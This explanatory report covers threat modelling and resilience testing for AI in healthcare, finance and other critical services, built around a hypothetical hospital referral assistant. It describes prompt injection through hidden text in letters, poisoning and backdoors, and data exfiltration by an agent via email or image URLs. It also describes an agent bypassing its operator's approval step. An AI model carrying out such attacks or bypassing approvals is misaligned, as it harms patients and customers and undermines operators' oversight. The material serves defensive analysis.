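# Threat modelling and resilience testing for AI systems in healthcare, finance, law enforcement and national infrastructure

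## What threat modelling and resilience testing mean for AI systems

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how someone could attack or misuse a system, how the system could fail without an attacker, and who would be harmed. Software engineers have practised it since the late 1990s, and organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use it too. The result, called a threat model, is a written account of what the system does, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what the operator does about it. Resilience testing checks whether the service that depends on the AI can withstand an attack or failure, degrade safely and recover in time.

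A hypothetical hospital uses an AI triage system with two parts in its emergency department. The first is a predictive model that turns each arriving patient's age, vital signs and blood results into an urgency score. The second is an assistant built on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own. The assistant summarises referral letters, orders routine tests and writes to the patient record. A threat model of this system would cover forged letters, faulty thermometers and an outage at the supplier. A resilience test might cut the system off during a drill and time how long nurses take to sort patients by hand.

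### The four questions

Most threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on the method at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each. To answer "What are we working on?", a team needs a shared picture of the system, often a diagram of where data enters, moves and leaves. The diagram should mark trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. At the hospital, a letter from an outside clinic crosses such a boundary when the assistant reads it.

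Shostack kept the question "What can go wrong?" loose so that executives and engineers could answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat. Aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of attack types, can add structure.

The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" An organisation can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it. The hospital could require a nurse to approve each test the assistant orders, or stop the assistant from ordering tests. It could also accept the risk and record why, or shift part of the cost to the supplier by contract.

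The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram and a list of threats existed. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "good enough job" instead. Shostack grants that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether later incidents become fewer or milder. These results matter more than usual for AI because of drift, the loss of a model's accuracy when the world or the data feed changes after the model is built. Resilience testing belongs largely under this fourth question, because a plan such as returning to manual triage is unproven until somebody has tried it.

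How well the method works depends on who "we" are. Shostack (2025), in *Who Are "We"?*, regrets having implied that it suits everyone. A system's creators have its documentation, its source code and access to the people who make decisions, while outside analysts have only what they can observe. A hospital that buys its triage model falls between the two, because it knows its wards thoroughly but knows very little about the model. The hospital's threat model will therefore contain assumptions about the supplier that staff cannot check, and they should record them as assumptions.

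### Threats, hazards and four properties that people confuse

A threat is an event or action that could cause harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness that allows that harm. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm without an attacker. At the hospital, a forged referral letter is a threat, and the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in letters is a vulnerability. A new blood analyser that reports results in different units is a hazard, and it could harm more patients than the forged letter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as the extent to which an event threatens a system, together with the severity of the outcome if the event occurs.

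Robustness, security, safety and resilience also have different meanings. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Robustness is how well a model maintains the quality of its outputs when its inputs change, by accident or by design. Security means maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use, according to the copy of the same NIST framework at myctrl.tools. Safety means that the system does not injure people, whatever the cause. Resilience is a service's ability to keep performing its essential function under attack or failure and to recover within a set time.

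A hospital's triage model is robust if its urgency scores barely change when a nurse mistypes a temperature, and the system is secure if no intruder can reach the server. The model is still unsafe if it underestimates the urgency of sepsis in very old patients. However well the model works, the emergency department is not resilient if the supplier's data centre floods and nobody on shift remembers how to triage on paper.

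Usage in the field is less consistent. Vassilev and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy generally, so a supplier who calls a product robust has told the buyer little. The buyer also needs to know which changes or attacks the supplier tested the product against, and whether the claim covers the model alone or the whole service.

### What machine learning adds to ordinary software

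According to NIST's *AI Research* page on security, some cybersecurity risks of AI systems are identical to those of other software. A stolen administrator's password, for example, would expose the triage system as it would any other. Machine learning adds further problems because of how it produces behaviour.

A programmer writes the rules of a payroll system, and a reviewer can compare them with a specification. In an AI system that turns vital signs into an urgency score, a training algorithm produces the rule by adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs fit past cases. Anyone who can influence those cases can therefore influence the system's behaviour. No document gives the right score for every possible patient, and testers can only check a sample. Even if the average result on that sample is good, the model may do badly on a kind of patient the sample missed.

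The errors are also hard to see. Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, whereas a wrong urgency score looks like any other score. This matters for resilience because the fallback (the manual or automatic non-AI process that takes over when staff switch the AI off or distrust it) needs a trigger. Unlike an outage, an unnoticed model error does not provide one.

Few hospitals build their own models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that relying on pre-trained models, which organisations use directly or adapt with their own data, increases exposure to tampering further up the supply chain. An outside supplier can also change or withdraw a model on its own timetable.

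A language model receives the developer's instructions, the nurse's request and the referral letter as one sequence of text. A well-built database application, by contrast, sends its commands separately from the data, so a patient's surname that looks like a command does no damage. Developers can mark the different parts of a language model's input and train the model to respect the marks, but following the marks is learned behaviour and can fail.

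Better defences may not close these gaps for good. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that, for any finite set of guardrails, the measures that keep a model away from forbidden content and behaviour, some adversarial prompt gets through. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules is enough to derive every true mathematical statement.

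The theorem does not establish how hard that prompt is to find. A guardrail that increases the time an attacker needs from minutes to months is still worth having. But testing a fixed set of guardrails once is not enough, so NIST (2026) presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

### The main families of attack

In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs or extract private information. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

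Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about these and works through the normal interface. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. White-box attacks make strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but testers use them to learn how a system performs in the worst case. They also cover adaptive attackers, who know about the defence and change their method to defeat it.

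**Evasion** means altering an input at the time of use so that a model gives the wrong output. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small changes shift the output most. An attacker without it can send many variants and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which vision systems misclassified stop signs as speed limit signs, and recognition systems misidentified people wearing glasses in high-security settings.

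**Poisoning** means corrupting the data or components from which a model is built so that it later misbehaves. A crude attack makes the model worse for everyone, while a targeted one spoils the output for a few chosen cases. A backdoor leaves the model working normally until an input contains a particular pattern, so ordinary accuracy tests usually miss it because their cases lack the pattern. Poisoning predates today's AI; researchers demonstrated it in 2006 against software that generates signatures of computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters.

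**Model extraction** reconstructs a model from its replies. NIST classifies it as a privacy attack, but an attacker can also use the copy to rehearse evasion without being observed. Other **privacy attacks** target the training data. Membership inference establishes whether a given person's record was in it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was used reveals that they have HIV.

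**Prompt injection** means placing text or images in material a language model reads so that the model follows them as instructions. The user types the instructions in direct injection, while in indirect injection an outsider plants them in something the model will read for somebody else. For example, a referral letter might contain a line in white type telling the assistant to mark the case as urgent.

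**Misuse of an agent's tools** occurs when an attacker steers an AI agent and so gains the use of its permissions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes agents as usually consisting of at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. If the hospital's assistant could only write summaries, the planted line could at worst distort a summary. Because the assistant can also order tests and alter records, the line could make it do those things too.

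| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Entry in NIST's 2025 index (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input, or an object that a sensor observes | In the black-box form, only the model's replies | .022; black-box form .025 |
| Poisoning | Training | Some training data, the model's parameters or its source code; for a backdoor, usually a later input as well | How data or components reach the builder | Data .013; backdoor .023 |
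| Model extraction | Use | An account that can send queries | Little in advance | .031 |
| Membership inference | Use | An account that can send queries | The record in question | .033 |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text or images that the model will read | That a language model will read them | Direct .018; indirect .015 |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Use | A way to steer the agent, such as injected text | Roughly which tools it has | None of its own; nearest is .039, compromising connected resources |

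An attack's technique and goal vary independently, so a threat model should record both. The 2025 index lists prompt injection under all four goals. The same planted line could make the assistant stall, falsify a summary, leak a record or produce forbidden content.

### NIST's taxonomy, 2025 and 2026

NIST published an earlier version of the taxonomy in January 2024 and finalised a new edition in March 2025, restructuring the section on generative AI and adding an index. Vassilev's slides on it also list agents and supply chain attacks among the updates, but the edition covers agents in less than a page. As the last row of the table suggests, users of the taxonomy had to classify an attack on an agent's tools under the injection that started it or the resource it harmed.

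The next edition, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), appeared as a draft on 9 November 2026. It is now numbered SP 2400-102 and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations. The draft adds an index of those attacks, separate from the general one, and keeps the classification by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. Until NIST finalises the text, it is prudent to note the edition next to any identifier.

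The draft also uses "SI" where its predecessor used "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". According to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey), the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI". Searches for American guidance should therefore include both terms.

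A taxonomy of attacks is a poor checklist for a whole threat model. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises NIST's list, along with MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques, for covering only parts of the problem. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but NIST's text supports the criticism on one point. The 2025 edition expressly excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary, so it does not cover the blood analyser with the wrong units.

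Other NIST publications cover more than attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also counts harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's controls, without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. If the hospital's assistant bypassed the approval step because approvals were slow, that would be a control incident, and a threat model that listed only attackers would omit it.

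### Why these four sectors belong together

Healthcare, finance, law enforcement and national infrastructure have different regulators and working practices, but in all of them an error can do lasting harm, whereas a poor film recommendation only wastes an evening. A patient with sepsis whom the hospital sends home may die before anyone reviews the patient's risk score. Police can apologise for an arrest based on a mistaken face match, but they cannot undo it. A bank can unfreeze an account, though perhaps after the customer's rent was due. The common practice of releasing software and fixing what users report is unsuitable in these sectors because people have already been harmed by the time the faults are reported.

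People harmed by a system's errors often had no say in its use. Shostack gives traffic cameras and border security as examples of systems that authorities impose. The last of his questions for outsiders is whether to use the product at all, but a patient in an ambulance or a driver passing a police camera cannot opt out. Someone within the operating organisation therefore has to represent their interests. Shostack notes that the US Food and Drug Administration pushes device makers in this direction by requiring a "multi-patient harm view" at the design stage.

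He also describes how Slupska and colleagues tried to model a smart lock's role in domestic abuse. The standard techniques assumed a trustworthy administrator, but in an abusive home the administrator may be the abuser. A police officer who uses a valid login to look up a former partner poses much the same problem.

Finally, these services have to keep running when their AI fails. An online shop can switch off a faulty recommendation engine and lose some sales, but an emergency department still has to treat patients and a grid operator still has to match supply to demand every second. Switching off the AI is safe only if the fallback works and staff can still run it. Operators therefore have to decide beforehand how much disruption they can tolerate (their impact tolerance) and then test whether the fallback takes over within that limit.

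## Describing the service and the losses to prevent

Shostack's first question is "What are we working on?" For an AI system, the service that the model supports is a more useful answer than the model's name, which teams often give. A wrong output usually harms people through what others do with it, so a team assessing the system needs to know who reads the output, who acts on it and who would notice a mistake.

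Describing the service takes seven steps:

1. Name the service and the people who rely on it.
2. List the losses that must not occur.
3. Set an impact tolerance.
4. Draw the data flows.
5. Mark the trust boundaries.
6. List every supplier, data feed, update channel and human decision.
7. Name the fallback.

Few teams complete the list of losses in one pass, because drawing the data flows tends to reveal some they hadn't thought of. UK Government Security advises assessors to first outline the users, data assets, components and interconnections, and to note their assumptions.

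### The hospital's referral service

The hypothetical hospital's outpatient clinics receive 600 referral letters a day, mostly from general practitioners (GPs). About 3%, or 18 a day, are urgent. An AI assistant built on a language model sorts all the letters into urgent, soon and routine, and clinicians check only the urgent pile. Booking clerks give the other patients appointments according to the assistant's label.

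The service is best described by what referred patients need from it, which is to see a specialist soon enough for their condition, rather than as "sorting letters". Patients rely on it, and so do GPs, who may watch a patient less closely once they have sent the referral letter.

Overall accuracy is not very informative because so few letters are urgent. An assistant that never marked a letter urgent would be right about urgency 97% of the time. One whose only mistake was to put one urgent patient a day in the wrong queue would be 99.8% accurate.

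### Losses and the impact tolerance

A loss involves something that stakeholders value and find it unacceptable to lose, according to Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis. They suggest naming the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each answer into a loss. The hospital's list might read:

- L1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm because treatment came too late.
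- L2: A patient endures avoidable pain or distress while waiting.
- L3: Outsiders obtain confidential medical information.
- L4: The clinics cannot process referrals.

Staff would probably add two events to the list of things that must not happen: an urgent letter goes into the routine pile, or routine letters flood the urgent pile. Both belong there, but Leveson and Thomas would call them hazards rather than losses, because each is a state of the service that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. The hospital can control how letters are sorted, but not how fast a patient's disease progresses.

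UK banks and insurers must set an impact tolerance for each important service. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) defines this as the maximum tolerable disruption, measured by a length of time and any other relevant quantity, such as the number of interrupted transactions. Firms must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability. They can find the limit by imagining longer and longer outages until the harm becomes unacceptable.

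Under the hospital's tolerance, no urgent letter should stay unread for more than one working day. This limit is the same whether the cause is a forged letter, a software fault or a flooded data centre, so the team can set it before studying any threats.

It also shows why overfilling the urgent pile matters. Suppose the clinicians have three hours a day for urgent letters and need three minutes for each, so they can read 60. If the assistant wrongly marks one in ten of the other 582 letters as urgent, 76 letters reach the pile each day and the backlog grows by 16. By the fourth day, some new arrivals will wait longer than one working day, so urgent patients will wait too long even though the assistant has recognised every urgent letter.

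The tolerance lets a letter that arrives on Friday afternoon wait until Monday afternoon, which is too long for some patients. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) uses an emergency category for people whom a specialist should see within a day, such as those about to lose their sight. The hospital needs another route for these patients, perhaps a telephone call.

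The hospital also cannot tell whether it is meeting the tolerance, because nobody knows an urgent letter is in the routine pile until somebody reads it. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity as outside its tolerance. By that standard, an assistant that promptly mislabels urgent letters has failed, just as an offline one has. Clinicians could read a daily sample from the other piles, but a sample of 30 would catch a single misfiled letter on only about one day in 20. Sampling would show the error rate over time but would not protect individual patients.

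### Data flows, trust boundaries and the fallback

The data flow begins when a GP sends a letter electronically or by post. Scanning software turns paper letters into text. The hospital's referral system sends the text and the sorting instructions to the assistant's supplier, which passes them to a language model run by another company. The model returns a label, and the referral system files the letter under it. Urgent letters appear on the clinicians' worklist, and clerks book appointments for the rest.

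A clinician who finds a routine letter in the urgent pile can move it, but an urgent letter put in the routine pile has no route back to a clinician. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing a diagram of a system's controls and feedback can expose such gaps before any detailed analysis.

Trust boundaries lie where letters arrive from outside, where labels return from the supplier, and where the supplier's updates take effect. At each one, the team should ask what the hospital checks. For example, the referral system should accept only the three expected labels and send a letter with any other output to a person, rather than filing it as routine by default. The team should also mark where letters go to the supplier, because confidential information leaves the hospital's control there.

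The fallback is for clinicians to read every letter. At three minutes each, the 600 letters that arrive each day would take 30 hours to read, compared with 54 minutes for the 18 urgent ones. The hospital therefore has to name at least four clinicians who would stop other work, and test in a drill whether they can do it.

### Listing the components

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service, including those that outside companies provide. A shortened map for the hospital might look like this:

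| Item | Who controls it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | GPs and outside clinics | New templates, more letters |
| Scanning software | Its supplier | Automatic updates |
| Sorting instructions | The assistant's supplier and the hospital | Edits to the wording |
| Language model | Another company, through the assistant's supplier | New version, withdrawal |
| Referral system | The hospital's IT department | New settings or default labels |
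| Check of the urgent pile | Clinicians | Staffing, time per letter |
| Appointment booking | Clerks and managers | New booking rules |

The regulator wants firms to update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. A new version of the language model should count as significant, even if the supplier calls it routine maintenance.

Suppliers can provide part of this information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a structured inventory of a product's components. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations that buy or operate software, including AI software, to request one. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on minimum contents for an AI version, in seven groups: the inventory document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure,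 security measures and performance.

The system entries include data flows and connections to external services, so a complete inventory would show the hospital that its supplier depends on another company's model. The dataset entries matter because, as *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out, poisoned or unrepresentative data can introduce weaknesses that analysing software dependencies alone would miss.

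The G7 list is voluntary, and the group warns that an inventory alone is not enough. The group considered an entry for how much a system decides on its own but left it out. That entry would have recorded the most important fact about the hospital's assistant, that no clinician reviews its decision on any letter it does not mark urgent.

Buyers should also expect gaps in these inventories. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined inventories produced by an open-source generator for 97,940 public models on Hugging Face. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every inventory identified the model, but only 39% listed datasets, 17% described technical limitations and 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Intended use was blank in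 every inventory, which may be due as much to the generator as to the models' documentation. The results do not show how well commercial suppliers document their products, but the hospital should check what an inventory contains before accepting it as evidence.

### Starting from assets

A team can look for what might go wrong by examining technical parts and their weaknesses, or by examining the system as a whole. Tampere University's *More aspects of managing risks* calls these approaches component-driven and system-driven. The UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, advises organisations to use both.

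Asset-based threat modelling is a component-driven method that starts with what an attacker could steal, corrupt or disable, such as the letters, the model or the sorting instructions. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that guides users through it. Users choose a key asset and a property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and draw a diagram of the system. The tool extracts the assets from the diagram and looks up known threats to them. Users then select the relevant threats, choose countermeasures and estimate the remaining risk.

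This approach makes expert knowledge available to people who lack it. In one test, four experts modelled a platform for clinical data and identified 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity expertise then used the tool on the same platform, and the experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found all the relevant threats. The test was small, and nobody could prove that the experts' list was complete.

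In a second test, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose to focus on the confidentiality of customer data. It considered the integrity of the letters less critical because an advisor would check them, and availability not critical because staff could still write letters by hand. This first choice reduced the number of assets displayed from ten to four.

The reasoning suits a firm that checks every letter, but the hospital's clinicians check only the urgent pile. If the hospital's team copied the reasoning, it would protect patients' data and set integrity aside "because clinicians check", and so exclude the most dangerous error from the start. The team could avoid this by naming the correctness of the labels as the key asset, although it would first have to realise that a wrong label is what harms patients.

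### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts with the harm and works back to its causes. Its premise is that accidents can happen even when every component works. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, its sensors falsely signalled a landing. Engineers knew this would happen but had not included it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

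AI fits this pattern well because a model can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to hazards, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes. Researchers have only recently begun to apply the method to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

After listing the losses, the team writes down the hazards, usually no more than seven to ten. The hospital could start with four:

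- H1: An urgent letter is in the soon or routine pile.
- H2: The urgent pile holds more letters than clinicians can read in a day.
- H3: Letters are waiting without a label.
- H4: Unauthorised people can read the letters.

H1, H2 and H3 can lead to L1 and L2. H3 can also lead to L4, and H4 can lead to L3. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "urgent letters must be in the urgent pile". It also specifies what must happen if the constraint fails. In this case, the hospital must detect the misfiled letter and bring it to a clinician within one working day, which it currently has no means of doing.

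Next, the team draws who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. People count as controllers just as software does. For each action a controller can take, the team asks how it could become an unsafe control action, meaning one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, shown here for the assistant and for the manager who can order the fallback:

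| Type | Assistant labels a letter | Manager orders manual sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Gives no label when a letter arrives as a poor scan (H3) | Gives no order when the assistant is offline (H3) |
| Provided | Chooses "routine" when the patient needs to be seen within days (H1) | Takes clinicians off the urgent pile when the assistant is working normally (H2) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Labels a letter before the blood results arrive (H1) | Gives the order two days after the labels became unreliable (H1) |
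| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because labelling has no duration | Ends manual sorting before clinicians clear the backlog (H3) |

Leveson and Thomas maintain that these four types cover every unsafe action, so a team that works through the table has considered every type, though not necessarily every context. The team is not allowed to delete an entry because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail too.

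Finally, the team writes scenarios that explain each entry. The assistant might choose "routine" because the scanner dropped a page, a supplier changed the model or somebody planted an instruction in the letter. The team also asks how a correct action could fail, for instance if the assistant returns "urgent" but the referral system does not record it.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older hazard analyses found, and more, at lower cost. But Leveson developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to STPA's own workshops for details of the comparisons.

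STPA can also miss threats because its diagrams show functions and leave out most technical detail. A vulnerable code library or a supplier's forgotten copy of the letters may not appear, and an intruder can read those letters without causing any wrong labels. Because the hospital's most serious danger is a wrong decision that nobody notices, it makes sense to start from losses and then check the result against the component list and a catalogue of known attacks.

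### How scoping goes wrong

Many studies assess a triage model outside the workflow it would be part of. Roberts gave 23 language models 20 referral letters written for the test, and the best models matched the consensus of four specialists on 18. This compares well with the specialists' own agreement before they conferred, when they chose the same category in 68% of paired judgements, but in eight cases the models could score with either of two categories. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also used hypothetical cases, 100 in total. In *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) examined ten earlier studies and found only one model in live use, at a hospital in Chile.

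Such scores cannot establish that a service is safe, because the same error rate can be tolerable in one workflow and dangerous in another. If the hospital's assistant missed one urgent letter in ten, almost two a day would go to piles that no clinician reads. In Chile, staff chose when to use the model and used it to correct human misclassifications, so if it missed one, patients were no worse off than before.

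Another mistake is to leave out a supplier's component. The hospital might test the assistant on clean text, without the scanning software. If an update made that software drop second pages, the assistant could label the remaining text correctly and still miss urgent patients. At the law firm, the analysis set aside the case files because they came from an outside service. The later risk estimate included a legal dispute over copyrighted text from those files, with an expected cost of about 292,000 Swiss francs, twice that of a data protection fine. von der Assen and colleagues advise teams to draw even the data collection behind a pre-trained model, although the supplier does it and the team can't see it.

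A list of who could be harmed can also leave out the people most affected. The Prudential Regulation Authority's test for an impact tolerance covers the firm's soundness, insurance policyholders and financial stability, so a hospital that copied it too literally would measure harm to itself and overlook its patients.

Instructions to a model can also exclude people's losses. Roberts's more detailed prompt told the models to choose the longest wait that put neither the patient's life nor a vital organ at risk, and to ignore pain and any psychological or social impact. It classed all degenerative conditions as routine, with a wait of up to 12 months. A model that left someone with severe arthritis pain waiting for a year would have followed its instructions, and the test would have scored it as correct. Specialists are scarce, and a hospital may decide to ration appointments this way. But it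 would be accepting loss L2 for some patients, so people who can speak for those patients should help make that decision before anyone writes it into a prompt.

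## Finding and ranking the threats

The hospital's team now has a list of losses and a map of the referral service. Next, it has to work out what could cause those losses and which causes deserve attention first. Several methods prompt people to consider threats they would otherwise overlook, but each misses some, so most teams need at least two.

### Walking through the diagram with STRIDE

STRIDE stands for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). A team considers all six at each component and trust boundary in its data flow diagram. For example, somebody could spoof a GP at the point where letters enter the hospital, and an outage would deny service at the point where labels return from the supplier.

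STRIDE is quick to learn and finds ordinary weaknesses well, but it is poor at identifying how wrong labels arise. The assistant can misread a genuine letter without anyone spoofing or tampering with anything. Huang (2025) adds in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that STRIDE is too narrow to deal with data poisoning, the behaviour of autonomous agents, and interactions between agents.

Microsoft, which developed STRIDE, published additions for machine learning in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019). Reviewers assume an attacker has already compromised the training data and its provider, then work out how they would detect this. They must also explain how they would discover wrong outputs that trigger no error report, which is the referral service's main weakness.

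The guidance compares each attack on a model to a familiar one and gives it a severity. Forcing a chosen wrong answer resembles elevation of privilege and is "critical", because the attacker controls the model. Causing random wrong answers resembles a temporary denial of service and is only "important". These parallels help security engineers and data scientists talk to each other, but the fixed severities may not suit a particular service. For example, Marshall and colleagues treat membership inference as a privacy issue rather than a security issue, but a hospital whose model could reveal that someone has HIV would rate it much higher. The guidance dates from 2019, so it does not cover prompt injection.

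Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, propose a version of STRIDE called STRIDE-AI. It borrows failure mode and effects analysis, a method from military and aerospace engineering. The team doing the analysis lists everything people produce or use while building and running the model, such as datasets, trained models and tools. For each item, the team records what it is for, what it depends on and how it could fail. They then match each failure to a STRIDE category and to the security property at risk. Because the analysis starts from failures, it also finds accidental faults.

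STRIDE-AI works best for an organisation that trains its own model. The hospital would have to ask its suppliers about most of the items, and Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that much of what an attacker can target may be outside the user's control.

### Catalogues of known attacks

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim and includes case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025. Version 5.1.0, released that November, had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) announced a move to monthly releases and wider coverage of agents. Because the catalogue is growing quickly, a threat model should record which release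 the team used.

ATLAS also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A team with little time can filter by this label, but excluding every unproven technique would also exclude attacks that may be used next year. Like NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS covers only adversaries, so it would not help a team find the scanner fault. MITRE lists stolen passwords and other conventional attacks in a separate catalogue, ATT&CK. Its October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

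OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a shorter list of the ten most critical risks to applications built on language models. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2025 entries as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses, data poisoning, improper handling of outputs, leaks of the system's instructions, weaknesses in the stores of text that a model searches, misinformation, unbounded consumption of resources, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. OWASP followed this with a guide to threats from agents in February 2025 and a top ten for agents that December.

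A team can discuss a list of ten entries in an afternoon. But Van hamme and colleagues point out that such lists describe kinds of problem and do not trace how a problem would arise in a particular deployment or what damage it would do. The hospital could tick off "prompt injection" without learning whether hidden text in a letter would harm anyone.

### Layers and attack trees

Huang's MAESTRO method divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: the underlying model, data operations, the software framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem of users and other agents it interacts with. The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that arise between layers. This process draws attention to neglected parts such as the monitoring system, where an attacker could falsify the data that would reveal an attack. The method also covers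 agents that collude or impersonate each other.

The drawback is that the list is very long. The ecosystem layer alone has 13 threats, including some that don't concern a hospital with one assistant, such as fake reviews in agent marketplaces and manipulation of agents' prices.

Attack trees work in the other direction. The team puts a harmful outcome at the root and breaks it down into the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving each one, and the routes by which each technique could reach the system. MATRA, a method by Van hamme and colleagues, applies attack trees to AI agents and scores the likelihood of each route. To set this score, the team compares the attacker's ability with the skill required, then allows for existing controls. Each objective gets the score of its likeliest route, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. If the outcome requires several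 objectives, the scenario gets the lowest of their scores, because the hardest objective limits the attacker. The team combines this likelihood with the impact to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

Suppose a patient hides an instruction in a referral letter to get a faster appointment. This works only if the assistant follows the instruction and the clinician who reads the urgent pile is fooled. If the first is highly likely and the second moderately likely, the scenario's likelihood is moderate, because both must happen. An instruction that moved a letter down to the routine pile would need only the assistant to follow it, because no clinician reads that pile, so its likelihood would be high. The tree shows that the hospital's only check is on the urgent pile, where hidden text does less damage.

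Van hamme and colleagues tried their method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In their scenario, a developer runs an online booking business and gives the agent access to customer email, the Telegram messaging app and the customer database. They identified nine harmful outcomes and rated eight as high impact.

One threat was the theft of customers' data. A malicious customer emails an attachment containing hidden instructions, and the agent reads them, queries the database and sends out the records. This threat scored 9 with default settings. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send the data by email or embed it in the web address of an image that Telegram loads automatically. The score fell to 3 only when the developer also restricted email to approved recipients and removed such web addresses from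 the agent's replies. The likelihood of a successful injection stayed high throughout, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

Another outcome requires no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent's database command omits the word "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings too. This outcome scored 6, which read-only access to the database would reduce to 3. The agent could then no longer cancel any bookings itself, so someone would have to run or approve such commands.

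These scores are expert judgements about an imagined business, and nobody measured how often the attacks would succeed. Van hamme and colleagues also concede that a tree includes only threats that its analysts know about or that are listed in the catalogues they use. Their scoring may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact, and they have not yet tried it on groups of agents.

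### Which method to choose

The hospital has one system of each main type, if the emergency department's tools are included:

| System | Start with | Check against | Look for separately |
|---|---|---|---|
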